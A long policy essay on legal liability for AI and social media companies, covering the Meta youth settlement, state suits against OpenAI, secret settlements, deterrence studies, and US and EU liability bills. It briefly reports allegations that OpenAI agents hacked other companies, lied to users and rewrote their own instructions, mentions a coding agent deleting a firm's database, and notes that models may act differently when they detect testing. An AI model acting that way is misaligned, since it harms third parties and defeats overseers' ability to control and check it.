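An independent auditor and the settling states will check that Meta makes the changes and that they work, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*. But Mondaq reports that the auditor's recommendations aren't binding and that the audit reports are confidential. If Meta's age checks miss half of all 12-year-olds, the states may find out while parents and lawyers for other claimants don't. New Mexico's arrangement is more open but relies on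 Meta to report its own compliance.

The settlement does not require Meta to change its default feed, which still ranks posts by how likely they are to keep people watching. Teenagers can switch to a chronological feed, but few people change a default. Meta can also keep infinite scroll and autoplay, although National Law Review mentions an option to turn autoplay off. The agreement does not cover WhatsApp or Meta's virtual reality products, and the money goes to state governments. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue.

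The states accepted less than a tenth of the $193 billion at which they had valued their case. But that valuation was untested, and a verdict would have led to years of appeals before anything changed for teenagers. Meta's shares closed about 1% higher on the day of the settlement, apparently because investors thought the limits on teenagers would cost the company less than the lawsuit might have.

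### Eight states against OpenAI

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October 2026, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Iowa has also sued, and its attorney general accused OpenAI of lying to Iowans. The eight states rely on consumer protection statutes and allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, coaches people to hurt themselves or others, and persuades teenagers to confide in it instead of their parents. They also say OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests its models.

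The states also say that agents hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how 15 states had already demanded an explanation from OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says it has found nothing since then that is nearly as serious as the July incident.

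EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that in its earlier suit, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent. The state could check compliance with both orders fairly easily by reading the advertisements and inspecting the sign-up process.

OpenAI can object that the complaints are out of date, because it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August and the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. But Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for children, found in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended, and courts are wary of refusing an injunction just because a defendant reformed after being sued. Meta had also improved its protections during its case, and Biedscheid barred it from weakening them for five years unless he or the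 state agreed. A similar order would be a small burden on OpenAI if it meant to keep its protections anyway.

### Could a court stop a model from improving itself?

The allegations about agents suggest a much more ambitious order, forbidding OpenAI to develop self-improving models unless it could show that they were aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals people intended. Idaho alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's behaviour has created "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", which an order about advertising would do little to remove.

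A judge would first have to define self-improvement. A narrow definition would cover only a model that retrains itself without human involvement, and a developer could avoid it by having an employee approve each step. A broad definition would cover any model that writes code for its successor, and an order based on it would halt much of the ordinary work at every large developer. The states' allegation that agents rewrote their own instructions fits neither definition well, because a model can change its instructions without becoming more capable.

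"Aligned" is even harder to define. Developers have no agreed test for it. They can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but it may behave differently elsewhere, particularly if it can tell when it is being tested. Unless the order specified a test, OpenAI couldn't know in advance whether it was complying, and a judge would struggle to hold it in contempt. But specifying one would give OpenAI a reason to train its models to pass that test.

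The legal basis is also weak. Consumer protection law deals with what a company sells and what it tells buyers, and a model that OpenAI uses only internally may never reach a buyer in Idaho. Public nuisance fits better, but under the New Mexico cases Biedscheid cited, a court can restrain an activity in advance only if it will very probably lead to a nuisance. A "plausible" collapse doesn't meet that standard. Courts in eight states could also reach different answers, and each would be regulating only one company and not its rivals.

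A narrower order might survive. A judge could require OpenAI to keep agents under test off the open internet, have a person approve any change an agent makes to its own instructions, keep records of what agents do, and report intrusions within a few days. An auditor could check all of this from logs and network settings without deciding whether a model is aligned. The order would also match what the states might prove, that particular agents broke into particular systems because OpenAI had failed to contain them.

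Even this might not work against a more capable model that got around its restrictions. A regulator with its own technical staff and power over every developer is better placed to handle that danger than a judge overseeing one defendant.

### Secret settlements and public decrees

Most lawsuits end in private settlements, which seldom change a product in any way that outsiders can check. Character.AI's agreements with five families are confidential, so other parents can't learn what the company paid or whether it promised any changes. Settling can also delay a verdict that many other claimants are waiting for. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal school district case in the spring of 2026 for a combined $27 million. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, says the companies themselves had picked that case to go first among hundreds. The next case is due for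 trial in January 2027.

Families have good reasons to accept confidential settlements. They get paid sooner and with certainty, and a trial might expose everything their child told a chatbot. The company may also pay extra for silence, because the evidence is worth more to other claimants than to the family that found it.

In the earlier example, a law firm could take any claim worth more than $3.4 million because it reused its evidence about a developer's testing. If the settlement requires the firm to return the documents, the next firm has to pay to obtain them again, and can only justify bringing claims worth more than $15 million. The developer avoids most of the claims between those two amounts, so it can afford to offer the first family a larger settlement.

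Anyone can read the terms of a public decree, and any state that signed it can enforce them, but the decree doesn't guarantee that the evidence becomes public. When Meta settled, its internal research was reaching the public record and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was on the witness list. The settlement doesn't require Meta to publish anything more, whereas the tobacco companies' 1998 agreement with the states made them release millions of documents, which helped later plaintiffs and researchers for decades.

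The law can limit secrecy in settlements without exposing families. Since 1990, Florida has refused to enforce any part of a settlement that conceals a public hazard, such as a dangerous product. A settlement could keep the payment and the child's conversations private while allowing the lawyers to share the developer's test results with other claimants and regulators. Judges who approve settlements for children could ask for these terms. The developer would probably pay less for such a settlement, so few families will ask for one without a legal requirement.

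## Checking whether liability makes companies safer

A company that changes its product after a lawsuit might have changed it anyway. Liability has made people safer only if the company acted differently, did so because it expected to pay, and hurt fewer people as a result. Meta agreed to its new limits on teenagers to end a lawsuit, so the cause of that change is clear. But most changes are voluntary, and the company may have been reacting to bad publicity or a new law instead.

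Publicity alone can have a large effect on how much safety technology companies develop. In late 2009 the American press reported that some hospital CT scanners had given patients far too much radiation. Galasso and Luo (2021) found in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* that makers of radiation equipment then developed more dose-reducing technology and more new products than makers of other devices. They attribute this to customers' alarm about the risk.

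Lawsuits also generate publicity and legislation, which makes it harder to tell what made a product safer. Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports that the chatbot suits drew lawmakers' attention in California, and the state passed new chatbot laws in 2025. If a suit leads to a law and the law changes the product, the suit is partly responsible for the change, but larger damages might not have achieved any more.

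Economists usually isolate the effect of liability by comparing places with different rules, as Akey and Appel did with polluting plants. This method works poorly for chatbots because developers usually run the same model in every state. Researchers could instead compare users just under 18 with those just over 18, or harms that plaintiffs have sued over with harms they haven't.

Injury statistics won't show whether liability makes companies safer either. Suppose 2 million American teenagers use companion chatbots, and this raises their suicide rate from 7 to 7.7 per 100,000 a year. Keeping them all off the chatbots would prevent about 14 deaths a year. Roughly 1,400 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide each year, and that total can easily move by 40 through chance alone, so the improvement wouldn't be visible in national figures. For now, the practical method is to run the same tests on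 a chatbot before and after a change and compare how it behaves.

### Changes that followed the chatbot lawsuits

| Date | Change | Related lawsuits | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors | Megan Garcia sues the same day | Work that must have begun before she filed |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines sued a month earlier | Earlier plans, and talks with two attorneys general |
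| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Garcia's and other families' suits | Federal inquiry, Senate bill, press investigations, California law |
| May 2026 | OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact it can alert | Suits over adult users | An idea OpenAI had already mentioned in August 2025 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI alerts parents if it bans a teenager's linked account for violent activity | Suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, 30 of them filed in September | Public anger over the shooting |
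| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Dozens of private suits, and Florida's | Planned share sale, and age-detection work announced in 2025 |

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s lost it the most users. The company announced the ban on 29 October 2025 and limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day until it took effect on 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). About 10% of its 20 million users were under 18 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

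The company attributed the decision to press reports, questions from regulators, and advice from safety experts and parents. It didn't mention the lawsuits, but that is weak evidence that they played no part, because a defendant has good reason not to say publicly that the plaintiffs were right.

The timing is better evidence of the regulators' influence than of the lawsuit's. Garcia had sued a year earlier, and Judge Conway had refused in May to dismiss her case. In the two months before the announcement, the FTC began investigating seven companies' chatbots, California adopted its law, and reporters found a chatbot modelled on Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a user who said she was a child. Two senators announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI acted. But Garcia's suit led to some of this pressure. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General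 Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) dates several states' investigations to a 2024 wrongful death suit whose description matches hers.

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). He has an interest in saying so, since it suggests his lawsuits work. Kathleen Farley of the tech trade association Chamber of Progress compared the ban to film ratings, which the film industry adopted voluntarily. But she expected other companies to follow because of government investigations and the public outcry that the litigation had produced.

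The ban is also easy to get around. Attorneys general told the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that it covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that it doesn't apply to a feature called Stories, and that a buyer could reverse it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI promises in its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18 accounts will go to the new owner. That helps only if the company knows which accounts belong to minors, and the states think it has probably classed many minors as adults.

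OpenAI's changes followed the lawsuits more closely. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, the company admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and it promised parental controls. It had planned to publish more later, but wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so now. A week later it said it would release the controls within a month, and it did.

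But OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had begun work on family features earlier that year. It also consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were then reviewing its plan to restructure. The suit probably brought forward a release that OpenAI would have made eventually. Getting the features a few months earlier could matter a great deal to a family with a child in distress, but it is a smaller effect than causing the release.

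The content of a change can be better evidence than its date that a lawsuit prompted it. The Raines asked for age verification and parental controls, and OpenAI has since introduced parental controls and software that estimates a user's age. The new alert about banned accounts corresponds to the failure alleged in the Tumbler Ridge suits, where OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's account. A company worried only about its general reputation might have made less specific changes, but it might also have fixed these same faults in response to press coverage.

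OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically enrolls anyone the system classifies as under 18, on the day the states' trial against Meta opened. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for Teens with stronger guardrails, parental controls* (2026) points to the lawsuits and to OpenAI's preparations to go public. The share sale is only partly an explanation separate from the lawsuits, because investors pay less for a company that may owe large damages.

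### Did ChatGPT become safer?

By OpenAI's own measures, ChatGPT became safer. The company reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that an update had cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. It later reported that a further change had improved safe responses by 39% in its tests on suicide and self-harm and by 52% in its tests on harm to others. But OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the tests, and it is a defendant in dozens of cases about ChatGPT's safety.

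Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT before and after the launch of the teen version. Stieber (2026) reports in *Some Safety Protections In ChatGPT For Teens Don’t Work, Watchdog Finds* that the chatbot gave a crisis hotline in 23% of the cases where clinicians saw signs of a crisis, down from 33%. Referrals to medical or mental health experts fell from 68% to 58%. Testers using adult accounts sent about 1,000 messages suggesting they were teenagers, and later wrote that they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version.

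Some protections worked. The chatbot refused sexual role-play, and Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, said its answers in a crisis were shorter and better in substance, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). OpenAI disputes the method, particularly the finding that alerts rarely reached parents, because links to parents' accounts take several hours to become active.

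The fall in hotline referrals is less alarming if the test was small. Chance would produce a gap of ten percentage points about one time in nine with 100 conversations in each round, but almost never with 400. A court-appointed auditor could run several hundred identical conversations every month at little cost, and would soon know whether the product was improving.

Both sets of results may be right, since OpenAI and the institute used different tests. Together they show that OpenAI changed its conduct, but not that fewer teenagers came to harm.

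### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have studied how liability affects manufacturers and hospitals for decades. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, combined data on large American manufacturers with figures on the cost of liability insurance in the early 1980s. At average liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15%, but at very high costs it reduced research. A company can save money by redesigning a risky product until liability costs get too high, when it does better to drop the product. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on production methods, as one would expect if companies were responding to claims about product design.

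This applies only partly to AI, because the study compared industries that differ in many ways and measured research spending, not injuries. AI developers already spend heavily on research, mostly to make models more capable, so spending 15% more might not make anyone safer. The shape of the relationship is more useful. Meta can pay its largest settlement from about a month's revenue and still redesign its products, while a few lawsuits can make dropping a whole group of users the cheapest option for a start-up like Character.AI.

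*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines whether liability can also discourage innovation. Around 1990, Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants broke down inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont mostly won, but spent millions of dollars a year on the lawsuits. After similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants, several large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Implant patents then fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own patenting of materials didn't fall significantly.

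An AI developer that sells access to a general-purpose model is in some ways like DuPont. If a start-up building a therapy chatbot pays it $50,000 a year, one lawsuit would cost more than the account could ever earn, so the developer may refuse the customer. But DuPont lost almost no revenue by leaving, whereas selling to businesses is central to most AI developers, so they are more likely to forbid particular uses than to withdraw. They can also keep correcting their models after the sale. Patent counts don't measure safety, and some of the implants that nobody developed might have been as bad as Vitek's.

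Medical malpractice gives the best chance to measure harm itself, because hospitals record what happens to patients and states have changed their malpractice rules at different times. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that capped damages for pain and grief between 2003 and 2005. Preventable injuries in those states' hospitals gradually rose compared with hospitals in states that made no such change, as deterrence theory predicts.

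Other studies have found smaller effects. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no decline in quality after states capped damages, but quality appeared to improve where a change in the law held doctors to a higher standard of care. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied American soldiers on active duty, who can't sue over care in military hospitals, though their families can. Treating patients who couldn't sue cost about 5% less, and those patients did no worse on any outcome measured.

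The most awkward result for supporters of liability comes from *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007), which compared accidental death rates, excluding motor vehicle deaths, in states that limited tort claims between 1981 and 2000 and states that didn't. It estimated that the limits saved about 24,000 lives overall, perhaps because lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. The figure is uncertain because states that limit lawsuits may differ from others in ways that also affect accidents. A similar effect is plausible for AI. If liability stops a chatbot from giving medical advice, it prevents some deaths but may cause others among people who would have learned that they needed a doctor.

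Doctors have licences, insurers and well-established standards, which AI developers mostly lack. The malpractice studies also measure modest changes to an existing system of liability, while AI companies are facing serious liability for the first time. The finding by Frakes and Jena may be the most useful for a judge, because it suggests that the standard of care a court demands matters more than the damages it awards. A ruling that the industry's usual tests aren't good enough could therefore do more to improve safety than a large verdict.

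### How liability can misfire

**Companies may avoid tests that could become evidence.** Ramakrishnan raises this worry about AI developers, but proof is scarce because nobody sees a test that a company decided not to run. Court filings in the school districts' litigation against Meta describe a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. The plaintiffs say Meta ended the research to hide the result, while Meta says the method was flawed. Ending the research didn't protect Meta, because the plaintiffs obtained the documents and used the decision against it.

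Hospitals have found that being open about mistakes can cost less than they feared. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) reports that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims may also have been falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may not explain the whole drop.

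*Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows that requiring companies to publish their test results can backfire, because a company that must reveal bad results has a reason not to look for them. Strict liability removes this problem in the paper's model, since the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk. But real companies also fear punitive damages, which depend heavily on what the company knew. A law could therefore require the tests and protect some of the company's analysis from use in court. Since 2005, American hospitals have had such protection for safety reports they send to approved outside organisations, though not for patients' medical records. For AI, the equivalent would be to protect engineers' discussion of a failure but not the chat logs.

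**Companies may settle quietly.** The five families' confidential settlements with Character.AI ended cases that might have produced rulings on causation and free speech. Calvert quotes a joint statement in which Character.AI and the families' law firm praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on safety. Parents can't tell how much of that praise was part of the settlement.

Since 1990, American manufacturers have had to report a product to the Consumer Product Safety Commission if three lawsuits over deaths or serious injuries from it end in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. It isn't clear whether a chatbot counts as a consumer product under that law. Congress could extend the rule to chatbots, which would warn regulators without identifying the families who sued. But the commission keeps these reports confidential, so they would do little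 to help the next plaintiff.

**Companies may abandon useful markets.** Character.AI's ban protected some teenagers but took something valuable from others. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* studied 2,236 posts by users aged 13 to 17 in the company's online community. In Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?*, the researchers report that 59% of these users had made their own characters and that one had written a three-book saga through the chats. People who post in a fan community are likely to be the keenest users, so the study probably overstates what the average teenager lost.

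*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes one user who said the app had helped with their mental health until the age limit shut them out. Another described a chatbot that continued with sexual language after learning that the user was underage. Some users suggested removing sexual content and keeping the rest. That would be better than an age limit if it worked, but Character.AI had already tried stricter filters and parental controls. A company that doubts its filters and pays for every failure will prefer to ban minors.

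In 1998, Congress protected companies that sell raw materials to implant makers from liability, unless they broke the contract's specifications or were themselves the implant's maker or seller. A similar rule could protect an AI developer whose model performed as promised in a deployer's product. The protection would have to exclude faults in the model itself, which only the developer can fix.

**Companies may move risky work into thinly funded firms.** In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) compared more and less hazardous industries and estimated that companies' efforts to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. The number of small firms in those industries could also have grown for other reasons.

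For AI the evidence is only suggestive. Google declined to release the chatbot that Character.AI's founders had built there, and later licensed the start-up's technology without taking on its debts. The families sued Google anyway, and it agreed to settle alongside the start-up. CNA reports that the buyer of Character.AI's app is a new company, but buyers often set one up for a bankruptcy purchase, so this doesn't show that the buyer meant to avoid future claims. Compulsory insurance would help people whom such companies injure, and so would making large corporate owners liable for what a subsidiary can't pay.

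**Companies may guard against the harms that lead to lawsuits and neglect larger ones.** Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained more generally in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that if an employer rewards only the work it can measure, employees will neglect the rest. Copyright owners are organised and know how to sue, which may help explain why ChatGPT cut off requests for their work but not Adam Raine's conversations about suicide.

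Meetali Jain, whose organisation represents several of the families, told Bloomberg that Character.AI's ban left the incentives in its design unchanged, although the chatbots can manipulate adults too. OpenAI's record is a little more encouraging, since it introduced the trusted contact feature after suits over adult users. But these changes don't address injuries that nobody has sued over. Fear of lawsuits isn't the leading developers' only reason to take care, since they restrict help with biological weapons even though nobody has sued them over a pandemic.

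Weil's formula for punitive damages would address this by charging more for accidents whose causes could also lead to a catastrophe. An easier first step would be to test the same models for harms that have led to lawsuits and harms that haven't. If ChatGPT became much safer on teenage suicide but no better at handling adults' delusions, that would be fairly good evidence that litigation works, and regulators could use it to decide where to look next.

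## Writing liability rules into law

A statute can settle questions that might take the courts years, such as whether a chatbot is a product or who pays when an AI agent does something nobody asked for. It can also stop people from suing. Lawmakers were considering bills of both kinds in late 2026, but few had become law.

| Text | Main rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective software, including AI, pay without proof of fault | Applies to new products from 9 December |
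| EU AI Liability Directive | Easier proof of fault and causation | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | AI systems count as products | In a Senate committee |
| RISE Act (US) | Shield for developers whose tools licensed professionals use | In a Senate committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Liability for agents' hacking if someone was at fault | Announced in October |
| CLAIM Act (US) | Easier suits by outsiders whom agents harm | Discussion draft |
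| SAFE AI Act (US) | Developers liable for models' unintended acts against outsiders | Draft |
| California SB 243 | Injured users of companion chatbots can sue | In force since January |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits and incident reports, which the state enforces | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shield for frontier developers after a disaster | Stalled since May |

Any federal bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers of Congress, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

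### Fault or strict liability

Strict liability helps most when the victim of an AI agent can't name a precaution that would have prevented the harm. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, covered this situation. The plaintiff would have had to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have been liable, however careful it had been. For torts that depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, the court would have presumed the state of mind it would infer from similar human conduct, unless the developer rebutted the presumption. The legislature ended its 2025 session without passing the bill.

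Under that rule, people whose identities an agent stole could win without showing how the developer should have trained the agent. The rule would have helped less after the Medicare breach, because a human intruder who read some program files and broke nothing might not have owed damages either.

Two federal drafts address harm to third parties. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents cause harm. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Removing the need to prove intent doesn't by itself make liability strict, so lawmakers will have to settle in the final texts whether reasonable care is a defence.

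Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed fault-based liability in their AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would remove the obstacle in the existing computer crime statute, which requires intentional access.

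Executives could also go to prison under the bill, and it would be unjust to imprison someone who had taken every reasonable precaution. This argument for requiring fault is weaker for damages, because nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable safeguard for an AI agent, and a victim with a small loss can't afford to litigate the question. A legislature could require fault for the criminal offence but not for compensation.

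### Who has to prove what

European countries have had strict product liability since the 1980s, but claimants still had to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, usually without access to the company's documents. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, classifies software as a product, which settles for Europe a question that OpenAI is disputing in California. It also makes claims easier to prove in three ways.

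A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it.

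The last presumption could make developers pay for more harm than they caused. Suppose 30 families each lose €3 million through a relative's suicide, and statistics suggest that a chatbot caused ten of the deaths, though nobody can tell which ten. The chatbot did €30 million of harm. If each family must prove causation and has only the statistics, the developer pays nothing. If the courts presume causation in all 30 cases and the developer can't rebut it, the developer pays €90 million. Awarding each family a third of its loss would give the right total, but the directive doesn't provide for that.

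The directive also leaves out many losses. Only people, not companies, can claim, and lost data counts only if its owner didn't use it for professional purposes. A European company in the same position as PocketOS, the car-rental software company whose database a coding agent deleted, couldn't claim under it.

The EU rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products released that day outside both the old and new rules, and the EU has since corrected it. The date may be hard to apply to a chatbot. A substantial modification can count as a new product, so a model released in 2027 should be covered, but a developer could argue that a minor update to an older model is not.

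A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the number has probably risen since. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant can't sue a company under the directive itself and can only hope that judges will interpret the old law broadly enough to match it.

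The national laws will differ too. Finland doesn't let manufacturers argue that science couldn't have detected the defect when they released the product, while Germany mostly does. An AI developer will want to use that defence whenever a model does something that no test had revealed, so people harmed by the same failure could be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

The European Commission had planned a second law to cover what the directive omits. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have kept national fault rules but let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business harmed by an AI system in Europe must therefore prove fault and causation under ordinary national law.

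In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would do less to ease the burden of proof. According to CongressDocket's *A bill to establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products*, a claimant who challenges a design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". California plaintiffs don't currently have to prove a feasible alternative. The claimant could, however, use circumstantial evidence of a defect if that type of harm ordinarily results from one.

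### Caps and compulsory insurance

In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law combining strict liability for high-risk AI systems, compulsory insurance and a cap on compensation. The operator would have owed at most €2 million for deaths and injuries from one incident, and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. The Commission's 2022 proposal included none of these measures.

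The case for a cap is that insurers can price policies more easily when they know the most they could lose, and that strict liability without one may deter companies with useful products. But €2 million might not pay for the lifelong care of one badly injured person, and after a larger accident all the victims would have to share it.

A cap also gives a rich company the weak incentives of a judgment-proof one. In the earlier example, a $100 million precaution halves a 1% risk of $50 billion in harm. If the law caps liability at $10 billion, the precaution saves even the richest developer only $50 million in expected damages, so the developer won't take it. The cap would have to exceed $20 billion before the precaution paid for itself. The Price-Anderson Act caps what nuclear operators owe, but federal inspectors also monitor their reactors. The new Product Liability Directive no longer lets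 countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for a series of identical defective products, as the old one did.

Compulsory insurance already exists for one AI product. A company that tests self-driving cars on California's roads must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. That amount suits a car, which rarely injures more than a few people at once. Lawmakers would have no comparable accident record to help them set an amount for a chatbot with millions of users.

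### Protection for companies that follow a standard

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it does certain things. The best argument for one is that it removes guesswork. In the earlier example of unpredictable courts, the developer spent $2 million on care when $4 million would have been best. If spending $4 million guaranteed that it would owe nothing, the developer would choose to spend that amount, because spending $2 million and risking a lawsuit would bring its total cost to $5.3 million.

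The guarantee works only if the legislature sets the right standard. If spending $2 million were enough to qualify for protection, the developer would spend only that much and leave victims with $6 million of expected harm.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, set a very low standard for developers of frontier models. A developer that published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on its tests would owe nothing for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does at least $1 billion of property damage, if the model contributed through a weapon of mass destruction or by acting, without meaningful human involvement, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

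The protocol could be a high-level summary of whatever the developer chose to do, with trade secrets removed. The bill set no minimum for the tests and didn't require the model to pass them. A developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety commitments for frontier models or by letting a federal agency test its models. Those routes are better because they involve someone other than the developer.

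The threshold is perverse because a careless developer whose model helped a terrorist seriously injure 99 people could owe $495 million, at $5 million in damages per person, but would owe nothing if the model helped injure one more. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, which a Democratic senator had introduced in February. The state senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, and it hasn't advanced since.

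The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give narrower protection from liability, covering developers whose products are used by doctors, lawyers, engineers and other licensed professionals in their work. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, a developer would have to publish and maintain a model card, which describes the model and its limits, and a model specification, which sets out how the developer wants it to behave. The developer could remove only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each removal in writing. The bill would not limit lawsuits by families over a chatbot that their child used at home.

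Lummis argues that professionals have a duty to check the output and stand behind their advice. That makes sense when checking is easy, as when a lawyer can look up a case, but less so when a model reads a scan better than the doctor does. If one flaw led 1,000 doctors to miss the same kind of tumour, each doctor would see a single mistake, while the developer could find the pattern and fix the flaw once. The RISE Act would leave the patients to sue the doctors, who may not have been careless, and would remove much of the developer's financial incentive to look for the flaw.

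In 1996, Michigan created a broad safe harbour that barred most suits over drugs the Food and Drug Administration had approved. That approval was a far more demanding test than publishing a protocol. Lawmakers repealed the safe harbour in 2023, after Michigan patients had been unable to join cases that patients elsewhere were winning.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one blueprint for federal rules, argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would give a developer's other obligations consequences. It adds that the blueprint does not specify the liability standard.

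### Who may sue, and whom

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must make clear that the user is talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also publish and follow a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

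The $1,000 makes little difference to a bereaved family, but it matters to people whose losses are too small to interest a lawyer, especially if they can join a class action. It also gives companies a reason to follow a rule they might otherwise ignore because breaking it costs each user very little.

Fixed sums can also add up to absurd totals. Illinois passed a law in 2008 that let people claim at least $1,000 when a company took their fingerprints or face scans without consent. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. The hamburger chain White Castle, whose employees scanned a finger to use its computers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The next year the legislature limited each person to one recovery. SB 243 gives companies some protection by requiring an actual injury, but California could avoid the same dispute by defining what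 counts as a violation.

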